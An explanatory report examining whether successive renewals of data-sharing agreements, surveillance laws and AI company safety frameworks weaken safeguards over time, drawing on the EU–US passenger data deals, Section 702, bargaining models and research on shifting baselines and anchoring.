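# Do Renewed AI and Data Agreements Drift Toward Weaker Safeguards?

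## What it means for a renewed agreement to drift

Many rules for data systems and AI are temporary or open to revision. Governments sign data-sharing agreements for a few years at a time, legislatures pass surveillance powers that expire on a set date, and AI companies replace their safety policies with new versions. Whoever writes the next version needs a starting point, which may be the old wording or the prospect of having no rules. The worry is that protection falls a little at each renewal, until the parties accept terms they once rejected.

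The agreements between the European Union and the United States on airline passenger data illustrate the worry. Airlines flying to the US hand over passenger name records, which include addresses, credit details and seat numbers. The 2004 agreement let US authorities keep these records for three and a half years, and a new agreement in 2007 extended that to 15. *PNR Agreement* (2007), a European Parliament resolution of that July, deplored the extension. In April 2012 the Parliament approved a successor deal by 409 votes to 226, though it still let the authorities keep data for up to 15 years, as *EU Parliament backs US passenger data deal* (Casert, 2012) reported. The majority argued that the deal had made enough progress over the 2007 one. It did require officials to mask names after six months, and EUbusiness noted that they could use the data against serious transnational crime for only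 ten years. But the maximum retention period was still more than four times as long as in 2004.

Even that comparison is open to dispute. Franco Frattini, then the EU's justice commissioner, told the Parliament in July 2007 that the earlier agreement had also allowed "dormant" storage, according to European Sources Online. If he was right, the real rise was smaller than the difference between the two headline numbers.

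### The terms

A *safeguard* is a term in an agreement that limits what a system's operator may do or makes the operator accountable. Examples include a limit on how long data may be kept, a rule that investigators need a warrant before they search a database, and a requirement that a company test an AI model for safety before releasing it. A *renewal* is any extension, replacement or revision that keeps the governed activity going, whether the parties call it a treaty, a reauthorization or a new version.

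The *baseline* is what the parties compare a proposed term with to judge whether it is a gain or a loss. For the majority in 2012, the baseline was the 2007 agreement. The *default outcome* is what happens if the parties reach no new deal. The old terms may continue, the permission may lapse, or something else may apply. Legislators sometimes set the default in advance with a *sunset clause*, which ends a law or permission on a set date unless they renew it.

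A *stated limit* is a term that a party said on record it would not accept, or a safeguard it said it would not give up. A party that abandons a stated limit has changed its position, whereas one that only criticized a term can sign without much inconsistency. When the Parliament "deplored" 15-year retention, it objected without saying that it would refuse. The same resolution comes closer to a stated limit on how the data should be transferred. The Parliament held that a "push" system, in which airlines send the records themselves, should be a sine qua non for any transfer, replacing the "pull" system, in which US officials extract the records from the airlines' computers.

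In this report, *drift* means a weakening of safeguards over several renewals, measured against the first text as well as the previous one. The term does not imply that anyone intended the weakening. Political scientists often use it differently, to describe a rule whose wording stays the same while circumstances change, but the cases below mostly involve changes in wording.

The choice of measuring point matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that a city council lets the police keep number-plate records for three years, and at each renewal the police ask to keep them for longer.

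| Text | Retention | Rise over the previous text | Multiple of the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | 3 years | | 1 |
| First renewal | 5 years | 2 years (67%) | 1.7 |
| Second renewal | 8 years | 3 years (60%) | 2.7 |
| Third renewal | 12 years | 4 years (50%) | 4 |

The retention period quadruples over three renewals, from 3 to 12 years (5/3 × 8/5 × 12/8 = 4), although no single request adds more than 4 years. Each percentage increase is smaller than the last, so a councillor who compares each request only with the previous agreement could think the police were becoming more restrained. Had the police asked for 12 years at the first renewal, the council would have had to vote on the whole fourfold increase. If a fourth renewal now cut the period to 10 years, the council could truthfully announce an improvement, but the police would still keep records more than three times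 as long as under the first agreement.

Ecologists call a similar pattern "shifting baseline syndrome." Edge's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome* recounts how the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the phrase in 1995 to describe how researchers each took the fish stocks of their own time as normal. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, attribute the steady lowering of accepted environmental conditions to missing knowledge of the past. Negotiators have an advantage because old agreements usually, though not always, survive in archives. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which AI capabilities call for which protections. The study found that the AI company Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of a related compliance document. Readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot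 check it against the old texts.

### Where a renegotiation starts

The easiest way to renew an agreement is to start from its last text. In the US debate over Section 702, a law that let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, a "clean" renewal extends the powers and leaves the requirements unchanged, according to Mondaq. Congress can also keep the existing text because it fails to agree on anything else. In April 2026, after talks on reform broke down, it passed a 45-day extension, the second stopgap that month, according to KIOS in *Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy tool* (2026). Starting from the last text also has a less obvious drawback, which Zhu describes for AI companies. An auditor who works only from the current version accepts every earlier unannounced change as part of the baseline.

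A party can also compare an offer with what would happen if talks failed, a comparison central to formal bargaining theory. Sophie in 't Veld, who steered the 2012 passenger agreement through the Parliament, opposed it and said the United States had made clear that it would suspend visa-free travel for EU citizens if the Parliament voted no. Compared with that outcome, a weak deal can look like a gain even if the earlier agreement was stronger.

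Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law ended automatically on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorizations stay in force until they expire, and Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives that date as March 17, 2027. From then on, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target, a stricter rule than the one that lapsed. The default outcome, in which the law lapses without renewal, therefore favours the agencies for the first nine months and their critics after that. In *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) wrote that by November 2026 the law's supporters were rushing to renew it before the program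 actually stopped.

Current practice, meaning what operators already do, is a looser starting point because it can change without anyone amending a text. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets the company justify a release by pointing to how little risk it adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Under rules like this, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals proceed with weaker protections.

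An external standard is a test that the negotiating parties cannot change themselves, such as a constitutional right that a court applies. In its opinion on a passenger-data agreement with Canada, the EU's Court of Justice required protection abroad to be "essentially equivalent" to protection inside the EU, and the means of securing it to "prove, in practice, effective" (quoted in the European Data Protection Supervisor's case-law digest, EDPS 2021). If a court told the invented city that six years was the longest lawful period, the eight-year text would fail, however close eight is to five. But someone has to bring the text before the court. In 2012 the European Parliament voted down a proposal to refer the US passenger agreement to the Court of Justice, according to WiredGov's *Parliament gives green light to air passenger data deal with the US*.

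### Four questions for each case

Judging whether a renewed agreement has drifted means asking what the parties promised in the first text, which terms one of them had called unacceptable, what would have happened without a deal, and how the renewed text compares with both the previous text and the first.

The first text serves only as a baseline for measuring drift. The House of Lords Select Committee on European Union's *Twenty-First Report* recounts the view of EU data protection authorities in January 2004 that the US undertakings on passenger data, though improved, would still not justify a formal finding of adequate protection, so a return to the 2004 terms would not have satisfied them.

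The phrase "the same party" also needs care, because an institution can abandon a position even if few of its members change their minds. In 2007 the European Parliament complained that the negotiators had concluded the agreement without involving it. In 2012 it had a vote, and voters had elected a new Parliament in between.

The question of what happens without a deal is the most directly relevant to why members approve one. In 2012, they may have approved the deal because they compared it with the worse terms of 2007, or because they feared losing visa-free travel. If fear decided the vote, a different baseline would have changed the speeches but perhaps not the result. We cannot tell from the vote count which explanation is right, and the same problem arises whenever a weak previous agreement and the harm of having no deal both favor approval.

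### Safeguards on paper and in practice

A safeguard's wording and the operator's conduct can change independently, even in opposite directions. The 2004 passenger agreement already provided for the push system. Three years later the Parliament regretted that the shift was years late, although it had long been technically possible. Someone reading only the text would have thought passengers had a protection they lacked. The 2007 agreement also cut the list of data fields from 34 to 19, but the Parliament called the cut "largely cosmetic" because the negotiators had mostly merged and renamed fields instead of deleting them.

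Practice can also be better than the text. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public document. Outsiders can compare two documents, but they seldom see enough of an operator's conduct to compare that too, even when the operator is a public body. For example, Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024. Mondaq mentions reports that reforms inside the FBI have reduced the number of incidents involving searches for Americans' information, but CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* found that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. It is therefore possible to be confident about how the wording changed but unsure about the practice, and a single verdict on both would hide that uncertainty.

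### Correction, adaptation and open reversal

A safeguard can weaken for reasons other than drift, such as when the parties correct a badly designed term. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", though Zhu notes that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Perhaps the old figure was a poor one because nobody could measure a doubling reliably. But a correction normally replaces the faulty term with a more usable one, and this revision left outsiders with less to check. Stelling and colleagues accept that some revisions may fix poorly calibrated commitments, but they object that outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening without a change log or a stated reason.

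Adaptation responds to new facts, since a rule can outlive the conditions it was written for. In 2006 the US government announced that its 2004 promises on passenger data were to be read in line with a new letter, which reflected "changes in U.S. law and experience". According to the notice, reproduced by Justia (2007), the EU had acknowledged the letter without objection. A party can credibly claim to be adapting when it names the new fact and changes no more than that fact requires. "Experience" is too vague to meet that test. The example also shows that a baseline can move without any change in wording, since the letter changed only how the 2004 promises were to be read.

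Safeguards can also change openly after an election, when a government that campaigned on a change wins and legislates. Voters can see that choice and later undo it. The change may greatly weaken safeguards, or it may strengthen them. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pressed for a renewal of Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took its seats. He had warned administration officials that "a very different 702" would otherwise emerge, according to Banner and Backbone. That version would presumably have put tighter limits on the agencies.

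Revisions do not always fit a single category. When Anthropic moved to version 3 of its safety framework, it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length. Stelling and colleagues cite this explanation as evidence that companies can revise openly. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the same revision. For 58 of them, readers could not tell from the company's account which commitment had changed and in which direction, and for 27 of those, the company did not mention even the general class of commitment. A company can explain its largest change openly without identifying dozens of others, so each term needs its own label. Openness does not affect how we measure the change, because the safeguard is still lower than it was.

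### The choice of cases

Each of the eight cases has a public record of successive texts and the arguments over them. Four concern data systems: airline passenger records, commercial data transfers from the EU to the US, Section 702, and the EU's temporary permission for companies to scan private messages. The other four concern AI: company safety frameworks, laws that legislators amended before they applied, voluntary commitments by companies and governments, and military contracts for AI models.

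The eight cases are not a random sample. Renewals are well documented when people fight over them, so the sample leaves out quiet ones, including any in which safeguards simply held, as well as agreements that lapsed for good. The cases can show how drift happens and what has stopped it, but not how common it is. Zhu comes closer to measuring that for one kind of document, company frameworks. Across twelve pairs of successive frameworks, 75% of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Zhu counted another 173 commitments as new additions. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI companies loosen their rules more than other industries do.

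## How repeated renegotiation can lower safeguards step by step

Since the 1970s, political economists have studied how the fallback in a negotiation shapes its result, mostly in the context of public budgets. In their basic model, one party makes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it. The model suggests that starting each renegotiation from the previous agreement is not enough to make safeguards fall repeatedly.

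### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local votes on public spending. An "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure to the voters. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes and the setter cannot change. Voters cannot make a counter-offer, so they choose between the setter's figure and the fallback without being able to vote for the budget they would like best.

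The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose we score an agreement's safeguards from 0 (none) to 100 (so strict that the activity almost stops). An agency writes the draft and wants a score of 20. It needs the consent of a parliament, which wants 70 because it considers the activity useful but risky. The parliament accepts any draft that is no further from 70 than the default outcome is. Knowing this, the agency proposes the lowest score that will pass.

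| Default outcome | Distance from 70 | Drafts the parliament accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 40 to 100 | 40 |
| 65 | 5 | 65 to 75 | 65 |
| 90 | 20 | 50 to 90 | 50 |

For any default between 20 and 70, the result equals the default, because the parliament refuses anything lower. Above 70, the result is 140 minus the default, so each extra point of strictness in the default makes the deal one point less strict. If the activity had to stop altogether without an agreement (a default of 100), the agency could get 40.

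If the parties renew the agreement repeatedly, with the last text as the default each time, an agreement that starts at 65 stays at 65. One that starts at 90 falls to 50 at the first renewal and stays there, because any further cut would leave the parliament worse off and it would refuse. Keeping the last text as the default can therefore allow one large drop, but it does not by itself cause drift, because after that drop it protects the party whose consent is needed.

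*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) gives a more general version of this result. Suppose a party gets b in each period if it goes along with a proposal and s if it vetoes it. If the same proposal comes back forever, going along is worth b/(1−δ) in total and vetoing is worth s/(1−δ), where δ is the weight the party puts on the next period relative to the present one. When s is larger than b, no threats or promises can keep the party going along forever, because it can always get more by vetoing. If the proposals instead disadvantage each party in turn, two sufficiently patient parties can both hold back their vetoes when s is between b and 2b. For example, a government may give way on data retention this year in exchange for its partner giving way on something else next year, even though its concession would look like weakness if viewed alone.

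The result for a default of 90 is more surprising because a stricter fallback produces a weaker agreement. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the logic with a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. If it is bad enough, they will approve a budget that every voter would have preferred to cut, because rejecting it would leave them with the old bridge.

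The same paper discusses a bill then before the US Congress that would have required federal programs to be reauthorized at least every five years. Its supporters hoped to eliminate outdated programs. Romer and Rosenthal warned that such "sunset legislation" could strengthen an agency if most legislators were unwilling to let its program end, because the agency could then present a generous budget as the only alternative to ending it. A sunset clause on a surveillance power gives the same leverage to whoever drafts the renewal, if most legislators want the surveillance to continue and the power would actually lapse without renewal.

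School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence. Until 1987, the fallback for many districts was zero or very low. Between 1987 and 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change made it much harder for school boards to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The boards wanted more spending and the agency in the example wants fewer safeguards, but the bargaining problem is the same. The party that had to consent was in a stronger position when last year's terms became the default.

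Real negotiations are more complicated than the model, which has one vote on one scale and a proposer who knows exactly what the other side will accept. A real agreement has many terms, so a proposer can raise one safeguard while lowering another. But the model does rule out a common explanation. If safeguards fall at one renewal after another, something other than the default must be causing the decline.

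### A baseline that moves with each text

One possible cause is how the consenting party judges the drafts. Suppose a parliament announces at the outset that it will reject any agreement whose safeguards score below 70. The first agreement scores 80. At each renewal, though, the parliament compares the new text only with the last one and tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the agency asks for exactly that much.

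| Text | Judged against the last text only | Same tolerance, but holding to the limit of 70 | Judged against the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| First renewal | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Second renewal | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Third renewal | 65 | 70 | 75 |

At the third renewal the parliament accepts a score of 65, which it would have rejected at the start, even though it still tolerates a loss of only 5 points each time. At the same pace, the agreement would reach the agency's preferred score of 20 at the twelfth renewal. A lower tolerance would only delay the decline. If the parliament accepted a loss of just 1 point each time, it would still cross its own limit at the eleventh renewal. Either of the other two parliaments in the table would stop the decline, although both also tolerate a loss of 5 points.

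Why would anyone judge proposals this way? Writers in several fields have described similar sequences, and they give different reasons for them.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who knows everything he needs to know about the risk he faces. The man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000. Each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move looks like free money. If he keeps going, he reaches settings so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune, as much as $10 million, to return to zero.

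This thought experiment is about rational choice and offers no evidence about how people behave, but it does show that good records are not always enough. At the start of each week the man may try out different settings, including ones far apart, so he can see where he is heading. But he has no reason to stop at one setting when the next feels the same. Quinn's solution was for him to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, because he will still prefer to take one more step when he reaches it. A negotiator with a stated limit of 70 has the same problem if 69 seems no different from 70.

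Pauly's shifting baseline syndrome occurs for the opposite reason, because people do not know what came before. His 1995 essay rested on little data, and in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* he recalled writing it quickly after a journal editor needed to fill a page. Later researchers have tested the idea by asking people of different ages about the same environment. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* reviewed 73 case studies and found very uneven results. In Alaska, the share of people who perceived a decline in water quality and availability was over 70% lower in younger generations than in older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found much smaller differences or almost none. The review also acknowledges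 that memory may distort the comparison, since older people can know more about the past but also misremember it.

Baselines can also move within a few years. According to *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, people judge whether the weather is normal more by recent years than by longer history. The researchers analysed Twitter posts and also found that unusual temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on them. Similarly, a parliament that no longer protests against a term when an agreement is renewed may dislike it as much as before.

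A third reason is that objecting takes effort. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how one decision can make a later one more likely. One mechanism is "small change tolerance", in which voters and legislators let a minor change pass because it does not seem worth a fight. A series of such changes can end in a law that the same people would have opposed if someone had proposed it all at once. Volokh notes that this apathy can be reasonable because most people have little time for politics. His argument relies on legal examples and reasoning about incentives, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates. Campaigners who want stricter rules can also proceed by small steps.

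Safeguards can also weaken when people take each safe outcome as evidence that slightly more risk is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on archives and interviews. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had repeatedly seen hot gas damage the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. Vaughan reports that they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. After the shuttles came back safely, somewhat worse damage on a later flight seemed acceptable too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She concluded that the people involved believed they were following the rules and learning from experience, and she rejected the popular account that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. This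 is a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster, and we do not know how many organizations were right to relax a standard in the same way.

These explanations call for different remedies. Publishing the old texts would help a party that has forgotten them but would do little for Quinn's self-torturer. If nobody will fight over a small change, the parties need a point at which they must vote on all the changes together. NASA's engineers would have needed to test the O-rings without treating each safe return as proof that the margin was adequate.

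### Anchors and first offers

The starting text could also influence people directly. In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls people's judgments toward it when they see it first. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions from a later study with 36 groups of participants. All four effects held up and were larger than in the original study.

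Bargaining experiments are more relevant to the question of drafts. In *First Offers as Anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) had participants negotiate in pairs and varied which side opened. The side that made the first offer got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator concentrated on information that contradicted the offer, such as their own target. In *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, Orr and Guthrie (2006) pooled a number of negotiation studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening number and the final result, so opening numbers accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

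The evidence for anchoring is weaker for what people are willing to pay or accept. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price and then to value goods such as wine and chocolate. Students with above-median numbers gave values 57% to 107% higher than the rest. But in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found weak effects at most. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) also used a random price for wine in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, and the anchor did not work in a large sample.

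Anchors thus seem to be strongest when people know little about the answer or think the number is informative. A draft agreement usually is informative, because it shows what its author hopes to get, so part of the first-offer effect may be sensible inference. These experiments did not have the same pair renew a deal several times, so they are better evidence that a first draft affects one negotiation than that its influence accumulates over renewals.

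### When the parties look ahead

So far the consenting party has considered one renewal at a time, but experienced negotiators know that a concession made today may be the starting point next time. Economists call this an endogenous status quo, because the parties' last decision becomes the default for the next one. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the theory, whose predictions vary a great deal with who can propose, who can block and what they are bargaining about.

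*A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (Baron, 1996) models a legislature that sets the size of a single program by majority vote. The program may grow or shrink, but in the long run it converges on the size the median legislator wants. Along the way, legislators may deliberately choose a size that limits how far their successors can move it. If safeguards followed the same pattern, repeated renegotiation would strengthen a text that started out too weak for the median member.

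The result is much harsher if the legislators are dividing benefits. In *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001), three legislators share a dollar in every period. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division, which takes effect if at least two agree. Otherwise the last division continues. In the equilibrium the paper describes, whoever proposes eventually takes the whole dollar, whatever the first division was, and the expected wait is at most two and a half periods. Some members even vote for a proposal that leaves them with nothing, because it also leaves a third member with nothing, and that member will accept little in return for a vote when their own turn to propose comes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a single permanent proposer. If no voter has a veto, the proposer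 can get close to its favorite policy from any initial default, given enough rounds. Three rounds are enough if the voting rule requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

Even when one party has a veto, the parties without one can lose ground step by step. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, changes the three-player game so that one member can block any proposal but still needs one other vote to pass one. In equilibrium, the veto holder's share gradually approaches the whole. The other members anticipate this and demand more in exchange for their votes, and the more patient they are, the more this slows the process. Laboratory experiments supported the main predictions. The veto holder's share rose over time, and it rose faster in less patient groups. In the theory, reducing the veto holder's power to propose did not change the final outcome, but giving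 the others the sole right to propose did.

This is an important objection to the moving-baseline explanation, because nobody in the game forgets the first division or overlooks a small loss. The losers give way because the veto holder can always win one member's vote and leave the other out. A weaker party with its own veto, like the parliament in the first example, could not be left out this way. Whose consent is required may therefore matter more than how well the parties remember earlier terms.

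Foresight can also lead to fewer concessions. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models two parties whose preferences shift with events. They choose repeatedly between two policies, and a change needs the consent of both. Suppose that both want looser surveillance rules during a terrorist threat, but one wants strict rules in ordinary times. That party may refuse to loosen the rules even though it favors the change now, for fear that the other will later block a return to strict rules. Such refusals make the existing policy last longer, so it matters more which policy is in place, and both sides become even less willing to concede. If they are patient enough, the policy may stop responding to events at all.

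Dziuda and Loeper show that when parties renegotiate repeatedly, requiring fewer votes to adopt a policy than to leave it can lead them to adopt it less often, because its opponents resist the move more strongly. If a law made safeguards easy to tighten and hard to loosen, companies or agencies might fight every tightening because they could not expect to reverse it.

Dziuda and Loeper conclude that sunset clauses can help, because a party has less to fear from agreeing to a change that it knows will expire. Romer and Rosenthal warned of the opposite. The two views differ mainly because they make different assumptions about who writes the proposal. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, the parties face the same two options and neither controls the agenda, whereas in Romer and Rosenthal's, the agenda setter alone decides what the voters can choose.

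Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending*, support the warning. In their model, two parties divide a budget between a public good and payments to themselves, and in each period one party makes an offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose one party, choosing alone, would spend 40 cents of every dollar on the public good and the other would spend 30. The efficient amount in the model is the sum, 70 cents, because both parties benefit from the spending. If a refusal means that nothing is spent on the public good, the responding party has no bargaining power, and the proposer spends only its preferred 40 or 30 cents. If a refusal instead leaves last year's spending in place, the responding party can insist on more, and spending moves closer to the efficient amount as long as the parties do not differ too much. When the parties are also patient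 and power changes hands often, even the one that cares less about the public good gains, because continuing programs protect it when it is out of power.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Safeguards could weaken over successive agreements because each negotiation starts from the previous text, because the parties learn from experience, or because bargaining power shifts. Researchers can test each explanation against the record.

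| Evidence | Moving baseline | Learning | Changed bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes before the change | Only another renewal | New facts about the safeguard or the risk | A new default, proposer or outside option |
| Response when someone shows the total change since the first text | Surprise or resistance | A defense on the merits | Regret, but probably the same vote |
| Where the weakening stops | Where a party returns to a fixed comparison | Where the evidence no longer supports it | Where terms match the new balance of power |
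| What would strengthen safeguards | A vote on the total change | Evidence of harm | A shift of leverage to the other side |

Small reductions in safeguards do not by themselves show a moving baseline. The veto holder in Nunnari's game also gains gradually, and each gain weakens the other players' bargaining position in later rounds. A single large drop is stronger evidence against a moving baseline than small steps are for one, because a party that tolerates only small losses would have refused the drop.

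Learning is the easiest explanation to claim, so it needs a stricter test. A company that relaxes a safeguard after a quiet year can say experience showed it was unnecessary, much as each safe shuttle flight seemed to confirm that the O-rings were good enough. The test is whether different evidence would have led the company to keep or tighten the safeguard. A party that relaxes its rules when nothing goes wrong but does not tighten them after an incident is probably not learning from experience.

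The parties' reaction when a new text crosses a previously stated limit can also help show whether they forgot the limit or gave way under pressure. A party that gave way often says so, because it wants its supporters to know that it resisted. If nobody mentions the old limit, the parties may have lost sight of it, or they may be embarrassed. Drafts and records of the debate can help distinguish the two, because negotiators who discussed the limit in private had not forgotten it. A legislator who accepted a weaker text for fear that the existing law would lapse, for instance over Section 702 or the scanning of private messages, was responding to bargaining power, even if the change was small.

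## Airline passenger data: the EU's agreements with the United States and Canada

An airline or travel agent creates a passenger name record when someone books a flight. It holds the itinerary, contact, payment and seat details, luggage information, the names of anyone else on the booking, and general remarks. The remarks can be the most revealing part, since a request for a religious meal can suggest a passenger's faith and a request for medical assistance can suggest a health problem.

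In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the United States passed a law requiring airlines that fly to or from the country to give its border authorities electronic access to these records. Officials wanted to assess passengers before they arrived. According to *Draft Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (in 't Veld, 2012), an airline that refused risked heavy fines and the loss of its landing rights. But complying risked fines in Europe, where a 1995 directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Negotiators designed the agreements to free airlines from that choice.

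### The four US agreements

The first agreement relied on US undertakings annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 May 2004 on the adequate protection* (2004). The Federal Register (2007), the US government's official journal, printed the second, an interim agreement of October 2006, with a US letter reinterpreting those undertakings. The third agreement, published by the European Union (2007), left most of the safeguards to another US letter. The fourth is attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 26 April 2012 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2012).

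| Term | 2004 | 2006 (interim) | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 34 fields | 34 fields, plus the frequent-flyer number | 19 broader types | The same 19 types |
| Retention | 3.5 years, plus 8 if an official had opened the record | Left to future talks | 7 years active, then 8 dormant | Up to 5 years active (names masked after 6 months), then up to 10 dormant, then anonymised |
| Purposes | Terrorism, serious transnational crime, flight from warrants or custody | As in 2004, with wider sharing among US counter-terrorism agencies | As in 2004 | Terrorism, transnational crimes punishable by 3 years or more, any use a court orders, selecting travellers for closer questioning |
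| Transfer | Pull until airlines can push, normally from 72 hours before departure | As in 2004, with easier early access | Push from January 2008 for airlines with approved systems, pull for the rest | Push for all airlines within 2 years, with exceptions, from 96 hours before departure |
| Sensitive data | No use | As in 2004 | Use if a life is at risk | Use if a life is at risk and a senior manager approves |
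| Redress | Complaints to the border agency, then to a privacy officer | As in 2004 | US Privacy Act protections, extended as a policy decision | Administrative and judicial redress under existing US law |
| Duration | 3.5 years | Until 31 July 2007 | 7 years | 7 years, with automatic renewal |

Summaries disagree most about retention. Under the 2004 undertakings, US officials had to destroy a record after 3.5 years only if nobody had opened it manually in that time. Opened records went into a "deleted record file" for another 8 years, for a total of 11.5. Commissioner Frattini was therefore right about dormant storage. In 2007, the limit rose fourfold only for unopened records. For opened records, it rose by about 30%, from 11.5 years to 15.

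The 2012 figures have also caused confusion. DW's *EU passes US data-sharing deal* (2012) gave the dormant period as five years, but the agreement allows up to ten. Five years is the limit on how long officials may restore a passenger's identity from dormant storage in cases of transnational crime other than terrorism. In its US delegation's *European Parliament Approves Passenger Name Record Agreement with the United States*, the EU promised that the data would become anonymous after six months, but officials only mask names and contact details at that point and can reverse the masking.

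In 't Veld erred in the other direction, or at least chose the harshest reading. She described retention under the 2012 text as indefinite because it requires the Department of Homeland Security to anonymise the records after 15 years but not to delete them. The difference matters if someone can reverse the anonymisation. But the department had not committed to deletion in its 2007 letter either. It wrote only that it expected to delete the data after 15 years, and left the decision to later talks.

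The clearest broken promise concerns records that the United States already held. In 2004 its officials promised to keep to the original retention limits even if the undertakings expired. They reopened the question in the 2006 letter, noting that the agreement would end before any record was due for destruction, and the 2007 letter applied the new 15-year period to everything collected since 2004. Suppose a passenger flew to New York in June 2005 and no official opened the record. The United States had promised to destroy that record by December 2008, but under the 2007 letter could keep it until June 2020. The Parliament's lawyers criticised the backdating in October 2007, according to Agence Europe's *Ms in't Veld criticises attitude of Commission and Council*.

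The Parliament was also right to call the cut in data fields largely cosmetic. Almost every old field reappears inside a broader one. For example, "Address", "E-mail address" and "Contact telephone numbers" became "all available contact information". Some fields also grew. The 2004 list limited frequent-flyer data to miles flown and addresses, but the 2007 list dropped that limit. The 2012 list repeats the 2007 one item by item, although the department must now delete any data that airlines send beyond it.

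Each of the four agreements has a clause stating that it sets no precedent. But the negotiators reused the purposes in the 2004 agreement almost word for word in 2007, and the 2007 data list in 2012.

### A court victory that weakened the Parliament

The Parliament sued over the first agreement on 27 July 2004, two months after it took effect, as the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2006) records. It argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers, that the Council had chosen the wrong legal basis and that the deal violated fundamental rights.

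The European Court of Justice annulled both of the EU decisions behind the agreement in May 2006. It reasoned that the transfers served public security, which the 1995 directive excluded from its scope. According to the Court's *The Court annuls the Council decision concerning the conclusion of an agreement* (2006), it then saw no need to examine the other arguments, including those about fundamental rights. The Parliament won, but the Court did not rule on whether three and a half years was too long to keep the data or 34 fields were too many to transfer. The Court kept the finding of adequate protection in effect until 30 September 2006, but the two sides did not conclude the interim agreement until 19 October, so no agreement covered the transfers for almost three weeks.

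The ruling also moved the subject into an area of EU law where the Parliament had less power. The digital rights network EDRi warned in *EU-US agreement on passenger data transfer annulled* that the Parliament could neither approve the next treaty nor challenge it in court. EDRi added that the United States might now sign separate deals with member states, and that these could protect passengers even less.

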